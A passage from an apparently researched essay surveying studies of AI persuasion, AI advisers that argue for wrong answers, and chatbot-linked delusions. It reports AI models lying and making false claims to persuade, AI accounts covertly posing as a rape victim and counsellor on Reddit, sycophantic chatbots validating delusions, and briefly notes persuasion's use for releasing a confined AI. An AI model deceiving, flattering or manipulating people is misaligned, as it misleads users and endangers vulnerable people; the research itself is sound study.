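|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | Several models | 13.9 |

The AI figure comes from the first two studies, and including the third lowers it to about 13. During another eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They then made about 50% more claims than before, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

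An average effect of 14 points is large for a political conversation. But the persuaders argued for positions that debaters had selected as easy to defend, so people would probably move less on a typical issue.

Among persuadees who began opposed to the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders. Some would also have switched after a neutral chat, but presumably fewer than 24%, because even the laypeople moved opinion toward their side on average. If so, and if the AI put off nobody who would have switched anyway, it won over between 24% and 48% of the opponents. Since 52% still did not support the position, even this persuader, on favourable issues, fell well short of persuading nearly everyone.

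Someone who moves from 45 to 55 has crossed over, so crossing over doesn't require a large change. This may be one reason the share is so much higher than in the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, which offered a neutral answer after the conversation and counted it as a failure to support the policy. Participants in that experiment may also have been more familiar with the arguments about immigration and the minimum wage.

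In the fourth study, canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, they raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, while Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and much of Claude's advantage came from larger gifts by those who gave.

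### Were some people easier to move?

Hackenburg and colleagues divided the people being persuaded in 14 ways, by demographic, political and psychological traits, which produced 49 overlapping groups. The AI was significantly more persuasive than humans in 45 of them. It may also have had an advantage in the other four that the test was too weak to detect.

This impressive consistency is in the AI's lead over humans, not in its whole effect. For example, the AI might move one group by 20 points where humans move it by 14, and another group by 8 points where humans move it by 2. The lead would be 6 points in both groups, even though the first group is much easier to persuade.

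Only two of the 14 traits, initial agreement and knowledge of the issue, reliably predicted the size of the AI's lead after a correction for the number of tests. The AI led by 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and by 3.7 among those at the 75th. Its lead was slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4. This fits the results on psychedelics and presidential candidates, where people seemed harder to persuade on the subject they knew better.

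The study also found that human persuaders of the same kind differed very little in effectiveness, with a typical standard deviation of only 0.7 points, and that no individual reached the AI's average. The standard deviation measures variation among persuaders, not among their listeners. Each persuader's score is an average over everyone they talked to, so two canvassers could both score 7 points even if each changed a few listeners' views a lot and left most unmoved.

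### More claims, more persuasion

These trials suggest that if most people share a weakness, it involves the sheer number of factual claims. In the 2025 UK trials, GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to supply information, compared with fewer than 10 under the other strategies. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Persuasion also fell when Lin and colleagues forbade their chatbots to use facts and evidence. The gap between the opposing chatbots shrank from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada, and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland.

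To test the idea, Hackenburg and colleagues included a condition that limited the AI to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI normally wrote 294 words and answered in under a second. With the limits, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. The difference between its effect and that of the coached debaters was then 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

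The AI's lead therefore doesn't seem to come from special insight into the people it talks to, since skilled humans did just as well once it had to write like them. Persuadees also rated the restricted AI's arguments as much weaker and said they had learned much less, while their ratings of how enjoyable and understanding it was fell only about half as far. But the restriction changed the length, speed and number of claims at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Across 13 conditions in the first two studies, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, though these averages can't show how individual persuadees responded.

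Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why more claims persuade more, and each has a different implication for how alike people are:

- Every claim may add a little, in which case most people are probably moving a small distance for much the same reasons.
- People may take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case, whatever the arguments are. That would be a shared weakness in the plainest sense.
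- Different people may respond to different claims, so that a persuader who makes more of them is more likely to hit on the right one for each listener.

The third reason would mean that people differ a great deal, and a simple calculation shows that it fits the numbers. Suppose each claim has a 9% chance of being one that moves a particular listener, and any further successful claims add nothing. Then 12 claims would move

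1 − 0.91¹² ≈ 68%

of people, and 37 claims would move

1 − 0.91³⁷ ≈ 97%.

The second share is 1.4 times the first, and the effect of the full-speed AI was larger than that of the slowed version by roughly the same ratio. But a model in which each claim adds a little less than the one before would fit just as well. Researchers could test the two explanations by giving many people the same 37 claims and asking which ones had mattered, or by randomly leaving some claims out.

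If the third reason is correct, different claims in a long list persuade different listeners, as in the earlier example of a message that argued from both cost and fairness, and the AI doesn't have to know anything about them. That would help explain why personalisation has added little in most of the trials.

People were poor at telling true claims from false ones. Those whose partners made a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that they had been lied to (a correlation of 0.05), and inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones. A persuader can exploit this by making many claims, because few people could check three dozen during a 14-minute conversation. The invented evidence in the conspiracy experiments relied on the same weakness.

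Chen and colleagues found that the information-based instruction used in the 2025 UK trials doesn't always work. In their second experiment, its effects varied widely between models.

| Model | Effect with a plain instruction | Effect with the information instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The individual estimates are imprecise, but GPT-4.1 also became less persuasive with this instruction in the first experiment. Chen and colleagues then had a language model rate how much each conversation relied on explicit sources and numbers, and the ratings were unrelated to how much people were persuaded. The ratings measure how prominent the evidence was, not how many claims there were, so they don't directly contradict the other results, but they do suggest that adding facts is not enough by itself.

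The tactic most closely linked to persuasion in these conversations was a call to action, such as urging the person to phone their state representative. However, a chatbot may do this mainly with people it has already persuaded, in which case the call to action would be a result of persuasion rather than its cause.

Information may also change people's opinions more than their actions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier evidence that fact-heavy conversations are less effective at getting people to take political action, and that an AI's effect on attitudes may not predict its effect on behaviour. For the donation study, they therefore told the AI to focus on what each gift would achieve. A persuader may need different methods to win agreement and to prompt action.

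### Ten months later

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their persuadees, and 2,782 people from the three attitude studies responded, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation study, neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect after about four and a half months.

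The earlier UK trials had found a similar decline over a shorter period, with 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remaining after a month. Conspiracy beliefs, by contrast, had not rebounded significantly after two months. Rebutting the particular evidence behind a belief may have a longer-lasting effect than making a general case for a policy, which people soon forget or hear someone dispute.

The remaining 1.9 points could mean that everyone kept about a seventh of the original change, or that one person in seven kept all of it. In the second case, only a minority would have been persuaded lastingly, even if nearly everyone had changed their views at first.

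Some of the effect remained, so it can't all have come from people telling researchers what they seemed to want to hear. But such a temporary change doesn't amount to control over a person's beliefs. It would be most useful to a persuader who needs an immediate decision, such as a donation, a signature or the release of a confined AI.

### Outside the laboratory

Several writers doubt that we can learn much about influence in everyday life from results like these. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, puts current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion in a broad sense, which includes deception, building relationships and swaying large audiences. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of large effects in the world than to the experiments, and objects that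 people in the donation study were giving away only fractions of a pound, which may be weak evidence about larger decisions.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that persuasiveness is the easy part, getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. According to Simon, they estimated that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and about $100 with ordinary campaign methods, a real but not revolutionary saving.

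If one voter in three agreed to a 14-minute conversation with a campaign's chatbot, an immediate effect of 14 points on those people would average less than 5 points across all voters. Ten months later, with 1.9 points remaining among those who took part, the average would be about 0.6 points.

There are good replies to these doubts. Getting attention is hardest for a campaign that has to lure people into a conversation, and much easier for a chatbot that people already consult. Marketplace reports that some US candidates are trying to improve what chatbots say about them, because voters ask chatbots about the ballot before voting. People may also talk to such a chatbot hundreds of times, and nobody has tested whether repeated conversations make the effects last or add up.

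Experiments may also underestimate how persuasive AI can be, because ethical researchers don't let it lie freely. Linch points to the covert Reddit study, in which AI accounts claimed to be a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. These accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of the forum's users. GPT-4o reached only about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's own test, where paid raters judged its written arguments. The two percentiles measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that lying made the AI more persuasive. Still, the Reddit result is evidence against the view that AI persuasion always gets weaker outside the laboratory.

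The absence of visible effects also offers limited reassurance, because private conversations leave few public traces and too many other factors affect election results for a shift of a point or two to be noticeable. Simon's point about settled views has more support. In Lin and colleagues' American election experiment, the chatbots had people's full attention and still moved preferences only slightly.

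None of this shows whether people share a weakness, because someone who closes the chat window after the first message might have been persuaded if she had stayed.

We can't learn about such people from these trials, which never sampled them. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited adults who were fluent in English, had signed up to an online survey site and chose to take part, many of them several times. They excluded anyone who dropped out before the persuasion began or failed a check that they were engaging with the conversation. The sample lacks people who refuse to discuss politics with a stranger or wouldn't do paid surveys. These people may be harder to persuade than the volunteers, though some may stay away because they know they give in easily.

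The persuaders were also always strangers to the people they tried to persuade, so the trials didn't test the influence of an AI that someone has confided in for months. Even among participants, a very rare but extreme response would barely change the average. If one person in a thousand had moved by the full 100 points, the average effect would have risen by only 0.1 points.

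## AI assistants that argue for wrong answers

In the political trials, someone who moved 10 points toward a policy may have done so because she heard a good argument for it. Questions with a known answer make a cleaner test. If a person answers a physics question correctly, talks to an AI and then answers it incorrectly, the AI can't have persuaded her with better reasons, because there are none for the wrong answer.

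She may still have had a good reason to trust the AI. If chatbots have usually been right when she consulted them, deferring to one is a sensible habit, even on the occasions when it leads her astray. Researchers who want to know whether people trust an AI more than it deserves therefore have to control its record as well as its argument. Cameron Jones and four colleagues did both in the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

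### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones and colleagues wrote 30 questions with two possible answers each: 15 on physics, six on probability, five on general facts and four on logic. One was which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward. (It moves forward, because the heavier air shifts toward the back.) Another was whether a jar was half full on day 5 or day 9 if the sourdough starter in it doubles in size every day and fills it on day 10. Participants in the first experiment got 49% right, no better than guessing. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

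Participants answered all 30 questions, rated their confidence in each answer, and then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor". This was usually a language model, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned and was allowed to lie. To establish a track record, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The researchers warned participants that the advisor might be wrong, but didn't tell them that it had been assigned an answer to defend.

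The first experiment retained 123 students, who learned the correct answer after each conversation. The second retained 128, who got no such feedback. In the third, with 420 students, the researchers assigned feedback at random and gave about half the participants a one-line hint instead of a conversation. The fourth retained 386 American adults and compared the AI with human advisers. The table shows how often people who had talked to the AI ended up with its answer to the final question.

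| Experiment | Final question | AI right in all four earlier conversations | Right in half | Wrong in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, feedback | Least sure of | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, no feedback | Least sure of | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, feedback | Surest of, and right | 67% | | 21% |
| 3, no feedback | Surest of, and right | 38% | | 48% |
| 4, feedback | Very sure of, right or wrong | 90% | 55% | |

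### How often people gave up right answers

In the first experiment, 82% of the people who had the final question right switched to the wrong answer. The AI did no better when it argued for the right answer, persuading 76% of those who had been wrong. But these people were unsure of their first answers, with an average confidence of only 21%. Jones and colleagues assume that someone with confidence *c*, on a scale from 0 to 1, would switch by chance (1 − *c*)/2 of the time, which is about 40% here.

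In the second experiment, where average confidence was 23%, the AI won 89% of the final disagreements. With the same assumption about chance, the persuasion rate is

(0.89 − 0.385) / (1 − 0.385) ≈ 82%.

That comes much closer to nearly everyone than any of the political trials did. But the chance rate is an assumption, because no group answered the question again without a conversation. It also isn't clear that people needed much persuading, since a person who is almost guessing has reason to listen to anyone who sounds informed.

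The third experiment is the hardest test because the AI argued against the correct answer each participant was surest of. Confidence in these answers averaged 95%, so hardly anyone should have switched by chance. But 42% of those who had a conversation gave up the correct answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only the hint.

Some people kept their right answers partly because the AI stopped arguing for the wrong one, which it did in 8% of this experiment's conversations, mostly on the final question. GPT-4.5, the model in the first three experiments, had particular trouble arguing for the wrong answer to the sourdough question and conceded 54% of the time. GPT-5, which replaced it in the fourth experiment, never conceded in 702 conversations. It talked 63% of people out of right answers on the final question, although average confidence was about 90%. Human advisers talked 33% of people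 out of right answers.

Nearly all the AI's arguments for wrong answers contained false statements, as did many of the arguments for conspiracy theories in the earlier experiments. Knowing the answer seems to have given people some protection. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that people who were right gave in 82% of the time if they were 50% confident and 60% if they were 90% confident. Among people who were wrong, the rate fell only from 83% to 77% with the same rise in confidence. If the protection came from stubbornness, it should have been about equal in both groups.

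Other experiments have found very different rates. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people switched to the AI's suggestion in 34% of the cases where it was wrong and 48% of those where it was right. The rate evidently depends heavily on the task, so no single percentage describes how vulnerable people are to wrong advice.

### When the assistant keeps being wrong

With feedback, people learned to distrust a bad adviser, but not completely. In the first experiment, the AI that was always wrong won 56% of disagreements in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. It then won 61% in the fifth, which covered a question the participant was unsure about. Participants had just seen it get all four previous answers wrong, and they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. It is hard to think of a good reason for following it, so this is the study's clearest example of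 an exploitable weakness, though the group had only 37 people.

Without feedback, arguing for wrong answers did not clearly make the AI less persuasive later. In the second experiment, it was as persuasive after four wrong answers as after four right ones, and the 10-point gap in the third could easily be due to chance. People did resist some of the false arguments. In the third experiment's early conversations without feedback, the AI won 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But people who had heard only false arguments were no more wary in the final conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

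Feedback can also make people easier to mislead. Among people who had seen the AI proved right four times, 67% gave up the correct answer they were most confident in. Only 38% did when the AI had been right just as often but nobody had confirmed it. The greedy trustee in the investment game similarly profited by repaying generously at first and then stopping.

### What the questionnaire measured

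Participants in the first three experiments also filled in a susceptibility questionnaire. Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018) developed it in *We will make you like our research*, mainly to study who falls for scams. In the short version, people rate how far they agree with 30 statements, three for each of ten traits. The traits include self-control, willingness to gamble, a wish to appear consistent, attitudes to advertising and a tendency to buy what others approve of.

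The questionnaire is a weak guide even to how people respond to scams. Modic and colleagues tested the full version on several thousand volunteers recruited through a BBC website, who rated how believable they had found ten kinds of fraud. The correlation between these ratings and the overall questionnaire score was about 0.25, so the score accounts for about 6% of the variation in the ratings (0.25²). There is no obvious reason to expect it to be better at predicting who will change their mind about a helium balloon.

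Within each AI experiment, the score was only weakly and inconsistently related to persuasion. When Jones and colleagues pooled all three experiments, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 3.9 percentage point higher success rate for the persuader (*p* = 0.005). Most of this association came from one trait, need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. People one standard deviation higher on this trait were 3.9 percentage points less likely to give in. After a correction for testing ten traits, the result was borderline for whether people switched answers (*p* = 0.054) and stronger for how far their confidence moved (*p* = 0.009).

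To see how small this effect is, suppose that the average person gives in to the AI 70% of the time. Take one person two standard deviations above average in need for cognition and another two below, so that each is more extreme than about 97% of people. Their rates would be

70 − 2 × 3.9 ≈ 62% and 70 + 2 × 3.9 ≈ 78%.

In ten disagreements, someone who loves hard thinking would give in about six times, and someone who avoids it about eight times. Measuring a trait with only three statements is imprecise, which makes its effect look smaller than it is. But even if half the variation in scores were noise, the true effect would be only about 5.5 points (3.9/√0.5).

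Expertise didn't reliably protect people. Those who said they had studied physics, logic or probability got more of those questions right at first, but the AI persuaded them just as often. This is surprising, since people who knew more about a political issue were somewhat harder to move. However, participants rated their own expertise, and only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", meaning a college major or professional training. We can therefore conclude that a few courses don't help much, but we learn very little about trained experts such as physicists.

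### Other tests of who gives in

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) found larger differences between people. The study gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Two-thirds could consult a chatbot, which gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one at random. They consulted it on about half the puzzles, and when it was wrong they followed it 80% of the time.

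Many of them would have made the same mistake alone, because people without a chatbot got only 45.8% of the puzzles right. Access to a wrong chatbot lowered this to 31.5%. If it affected only the 52.8% of cases in which people consulted it, it reduced accuracy in those cases by

(45.8 − 31.5) / 0.528 ≈ 27 points.

People who scored one standard deviation higher on a two-minute intelligence test had about 77% lower odds of following a wrong answer. That difference would take someone from following 80% of wrong answers to following about 48%. Greater trust in AI multiplied the odds by about 3.5. People high in need for cognition consulted the chatbot less and did better when it was wrong, but once they had consulted it, they weren't reliably better at rejecting its wrong answers.

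These differences are much larger than any the susceptibility questionnaire revealed. This may be partly because an intelligence test measures the ability to solve the puzzle, and someone who can solve it can see that the chatbot is wrong. But reasoning tests don't always predict who is susceptible. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* tested persuasion techniques without AI on several thousand people. Scores on a similar set of puzzles explained only about 1% of the variation in susceptibility, and the link was no longer significant after the researchers added controls.

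Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, looked for vulnerable groups among 205 people. Each person saw an AI's answers and explanations for 40 questions, and 30 of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7. When they said they were judging by the explanation, their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones.

Fan and colleagues conclude that younger people, less educated people and those who already trusted AI were the most vulnerable. People aged 18 to 24 trusted right answers only 0.14 points more than wrong ones, while the gap was about 0.6 points among people aged 45 to 64 and 1.07 among the five participants aged 65 or over. The gap was 0.19 among people with less formal education and nearly 0.6 among those with a bachelor's or master's degree. Many of the youngest participants were probably students who hadn't finished a degree,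 so the age and education differences may be largely the same result. The analysis also treats each person's 40 ratings as if they came from 40 different people, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Whether people who began with strong trust in AI were more vulnerable depends on what counts as vulnerable. They gave wrong answers a high average rating of 4.61, but they gave right answers 5.78, and that gap of 1.17 is even larger than the oldest group's. They were more inclined to believe the AI in general, but also better than most at telling right answers from wrong ones.

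### Alike, or different in ways nobody measured?

The questionnaire's weak results could mean that people share this weakness to a similar degree, or that they differ in ways that questions about shopping and gambling don't capture. The intelligence results support the second explanation, at least for puzzles.

Need for cognition accounts for less than 1% of the variation in who gave in, but this doesn't show whether some people are more susceptible than others. If everyone had a 70% chance of giving in, some would still give in and others wouldn't, and no questionnaire could predict which. With only one answer from each person, we can't tell luck from real differences between people.

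Testing each person repeatedly could help show whether a weakness is shared or whether one group is far more vulnerable than the rest. Suppose an AI argues for the wrong answer to 20 questions with each person and succeeds 14 times on average. If everyone is equally susceptible, nearly everyone will be persuaded between 10 and 18 times. If half the people give in 95% of the time and the other half 45%, the totals will cluster around 19 and 9.

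Even a few questions per person would help distinguish equal from uneven susceptibility. With three disagreements, 34% of people would give in every time if everyone were equally susceptible (0.7³), compared with 47% in the uneven case. Participants in the first three experiments each faced three disagreements, but they were much surer of some answers than others, and feedback changed many people's trust during the experiments.

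Researchers would also need to look at which questions people gave in on. Someone who knows about balloons but not probability might reject a wrong answer about balloons and accept one about probability, while her neighbour does the reverse. Their scores would match, but a persuader would need a different false claim for each. If they gave in because they lacked knowledge, they would still share a habit of deferring when they couldn't check the answer.

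Questions with known answers suit this kind of test better than political arguments because researchers can keep supplying new questions. Researchers could withhold feedback until the end, since the AI's persuasiveness didn't change systematically from one conversation to the next in the second experiment. In the study by Fan and colleagues, trust fell by only about 0.2 points over 40 questions.

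That study's ratings may also reflect lasting differences between people. After ten low ratings in a row, the next rating averaged about 2, and after ten high ones it averaged more than 5.8. Fan and colleagues think repeatedly detecting bad explanations reduced people's trust. But a person who gives ten low ratings in a row probably gives low ratings in general, so the same pattern could appear even if nobody's trust had changed. Testing the same people again a few weeks later, with new questions, would show whether those who resisted persuasion the first time resisted it again.

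## Strong effects that reach only a minority

Three kinds of input affect some people drastically and others hardly at all: hypnotic suggestions, flashing images that cause seizures, and long chatbot conversations that seem to reinforce delusions. Hypnosis researchers have retested people for decades and found that those who resist suggestions once usually resist them again years later.

### Who responds to hypnosis

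In a standard test, the hypnotist reads out an induction, which typically asks the person to relax and concentrate, and then makes a fixed series of suggestions. *Hypnotizability and Disordered Personality Styles in Cluster A Personality Disorders* describes one widely used test, Form C of the Stanford Hypnotic Susceptibility Scale. Two of its 12 suggestions are for simple movements, such as a hand sinking as if it were heavy. Two more tell the person they can't do something, such as bend a stiff arm, and then challenge them to try. The other eight concern perception, memory or thought. The hypnotist uses set criteria to judge whether the person follows each suggestion, and gives a point for each one they do.

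Everyone hears nearly the same words, so differences in score come mostly from the listeners. *No Association Between Hypnotizability and Basal Ganglia Morphometry* (2026) used Form A of the scale, on which a score of 8 or more out of 12 counts as high and 4 or less as low. About 15% of people score high, 15% score low, and 70% fall in between. *Hypnosis in psychotherapy, psychosomatics and medicine. A brief overview* gives a wider range of 10 to 25% for each end and warns that most of the studies tested students. On a shorter test, high scores were unusually common among people attending a hypnosis congress and unusually rare among patients.

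Many researchers describe the scores as a bell curve, but *HGSHS-5:G*, a study of that shorter test, disputes this. Early work on the Stanford scale found two peaks. Two peaks would suggest two kinds of people, rather than some susceptibility in nearly everyone, as a bell curve would suggest.

Scores rise modestly during childhood and adolescence and decline gradually in old age, according to *Hypnosis as a Mechanism of Emotion Regulation and Self-Integration* (2026). In 1989 Piccione, Hilgard and Zimbardo reported retesting 50 former Stanford students after 25 years. The correlation between the first and last scores was 0.71, which is strong evidence of a lasting difference between people. The old scores accounted for about half of the variation in the new ones (0.71²).

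Lowering a hand on suggestion is harmless, so it doesn't show whether hypnosis can make people act against their own interests. In 1965 Martin Orne and Frederick Evans asked six deeply hypnotised people to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of acid and throw acid at an assistant. Hidden precautions kept everyone safe. Five of the six did all three, but so did all six people in a comparison group who were pretending to be hypnotised. Participants said afterwards that they had assumed the experimenters wouldn't let anyone get hurt.

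Hypnosis therefore wasn't needed to get people to do these things. They seem to have shared a trust in the experimenters, which was reasonable and, in this case, correct. Because of that trust, the experiment didn't test whether hypnosis can make people do something they truly believe is harmful, and an experiment that did would be hard to justify. Writers who cite hypnosis as a model for superhuman persuasion also have to take into account that the people in these tests volunteered, and that some low scorers may not have wanted to be hypnotised.

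### Flashing images and the Pokémon broadcast

In photosensitive epilepsy, flashing lights or certain patterns trigger seizures. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* cites a common estimate that one person in 4,000 (0.025%) has the condition. Doctors test for photosensitivity by flashing lights at different speeds while recording the brain's electrical activity. Estimates of how many people would show an abnormal brain response range from 0.3% to 8%. Many of these people have never had a seizure, and some never will. Photosensitivity is most common between the ages of 8 and 25.

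On 16 December 1997, an episode of the Pokémon cartoon on Japanese television showed red and blue flashes, alternating about 12 times a second, for several seconds. Ambulances took 685 children to hospital. News reports put the audience at about 4.6 million households, so the rate was

685 / 4,600,000 ≈ 0.015%,

or about one child for every 6,700 households. The rate per viewer was lower still if more than one person was watching in many homes.

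The 685 children didn't all have confirmed seizures. *Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy*, a study of 31 Chinese children, says they had seizures, but *Stroboscopic light stimulation safety within and beyond laboratory settings* (2026) refers more cautiously to "seizures and other symptoms". About 12,000 other children reported milder complaints, such as headaches and nausea. In 2001 Benjamin Radford and Robert Bartholomew argued that anxiety, spread partly by the news coverage, explained most of the symptoms. Even if the flashes caused all these cases, they affected only about one child for every 360 households.

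Some of the seizures were certainly real, and *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings* reports that 76% of the seizure cases were first seizures. Research summarised in *Photo-Dependent Reflex Seizures* suggests that healthy young people can have a hidden photosensitivity, which deep red flicker can reveal. On that view, the cartoon exposed a susceptibility the children already had, rather than giving them epilepsy.

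The flashes didn't affect all susceptible viewers, either. If there was one viewer per household and only 0.3% had the abnormal brain response, about 13,800 susceptible people were watching, and the 685 children were about 5% of them. A larger audience or a higher rate of photosensitivity would make that share smaller.

These flashes are the closest real example of a burst of light that acts directly on the brain, but they fall far short of an exploit that works on everyone. They gave a few viewers convulsions and had no noticeable effect on most, whereas the altered photographs in the vision experiments slightly shifted people's choices. A seizure also disrupts behaviour without steering it toward anything a persuader might want.

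Because the harmful input was fixed, broadcasters could protect susceptible people without knowing who they were. *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* describes rules that restrict flashes that come faster than three per second or cover more than a quarter of the screen. After Japan introduced such rules, fewer people there had seizures that doctors attributed to television. A chatbot writes something new for every user, so there is no fixed sequence to ban.

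### Delusions in people who use chatbots

A delusion is a belief that stays fixed despite contrary evidence. Since 2025, journalists and psychiatrists have described people who developed delusions, or became more convinced of ones they already had, during long conversations with chatbots. The media often call this "AI psychosis", although most cases involve delusions without the hallucinations or disordered thinking that psychosis can also include.

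The published cases usually have more than one possible cause. The patient in *You're Not Crazy* was a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis, but she was taking a stimulant for attention-deficit disorder and had missed 36 hours of sleep while on call. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with drug-induced mania. A chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

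*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. Its replies suggested she had supernatural powers. But she also arrived at hospital with a low fever after a week without sleep, and her doctors investigated physical causes. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who thought online media were sending him coded messages. He was already in treatment for psychosis when he began spending most evenings talking to an AI, so those conversations can't explain how his illness began.

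Two studies searched hospital records for more cases. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* (2026) covers records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center from December 2022 to April 2026. It identified 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI, and its raters judged that 28 of them had AI psychosis. In 18 of the 28, they thought AI had mainly amplified an existing problem. Another 28 of the 73 had no recorded conversations with AI but had delusions about it, as earlier patients did about radio and television.

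Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38, or about one in 1,400, for whom chatbot use seemed to have done harm, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. PsyPost reports that 11 of the 38 had worsened delusions. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, believes that many more cases went undetected, because the search could find only patients whose chatbot use staff had recorded. The researchers also stress that their study doesn't show that chatbots caused the harm.

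The largest collection of personal accounts comes from a support group's website. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues analysed 185 reports, about half of them from friends and relatives, in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (2026). Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, most often a belief that the AI was conscious. In 50 of those 102, they judged that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Four reports described a suicide. People came to the site because they believed a chatbot had caused harm, so the reports can't show how common such harm is.

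### What OpenAI's estimate measures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.07% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody outside OpenAI has checked the estimate, and that it doesn't distinguish psychosis in general from delusions linked to AI.

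OpenAI's count will include some people who were ill before they used ChatGPT, so it isn't an estimate of how many people ChatGPT harmed. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia. If ChatGPT's users were typical of the world's population, about 2.7 million of them would have it, nearly five times the number OpenAI flagged.

Some of the people flagged won't have been ill at all. OpenAI acknowledges that its system has to accept false positives in order to catch enough real cases. Suppose that 0.05% of users really show signs, and that the system catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else. It then flags

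0.8 × 0.05% + 0.03% ≈ 0.07%

of users, and three in seven of those people are false alarms. The estimate can also be too low, since someone may hide a delusion or discuss it with another chatbot.

To find the share of users the chatbot harms, researchers would need to know how many would have become ill without it. If 0.06% would have shown signs anyway, the chatbot accounts for the remaining 0.01%, or 80,000 people in that week. If 0.08% would have, it helps more people than it harms.

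Nobody has made that comparison, and comparing users with non-users wouldn't be enough. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed 952 Americans aged 18 to 25. On a questionnaire about early symptoms of psychosis, people who had used generative AI scored 13.9 on average and people who never had scored 13.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But those who used chatbots several times a day scored 21.8, compared with 12.7 for lighter users. Because the survey was taken at a single point in time, it can't show whether heavy use worsens symptoms or people with symptoms turn to chatbots more, perhaps because they are lonely.

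*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) notes that it would be unethical to run an experiment that gave people a chatbot designed to encourage delusions. A company could instead give a random half of its users an extra safeguard and compare how many people in each half later needed treatment. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that delusional language escalated much less when the AI adjusted its replies to signs of delusion, which is some reason to think a safeguard would help. The trial would need millions of users because the outcomes are so rare, but the largest companies have that many. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford are planning a more modest study that will compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

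### How agreement can build on itself

The leading explanation is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter users. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that match what they already believe, accurate or not. Someone who mentions an odd idea may therefore get encouragement, state the idea more boldly and get more encouragement, a cycle that Au Yeung and colleagues call an echo chamber of one.

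*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in 21% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations lasted more than twice as long as they otherwise did.

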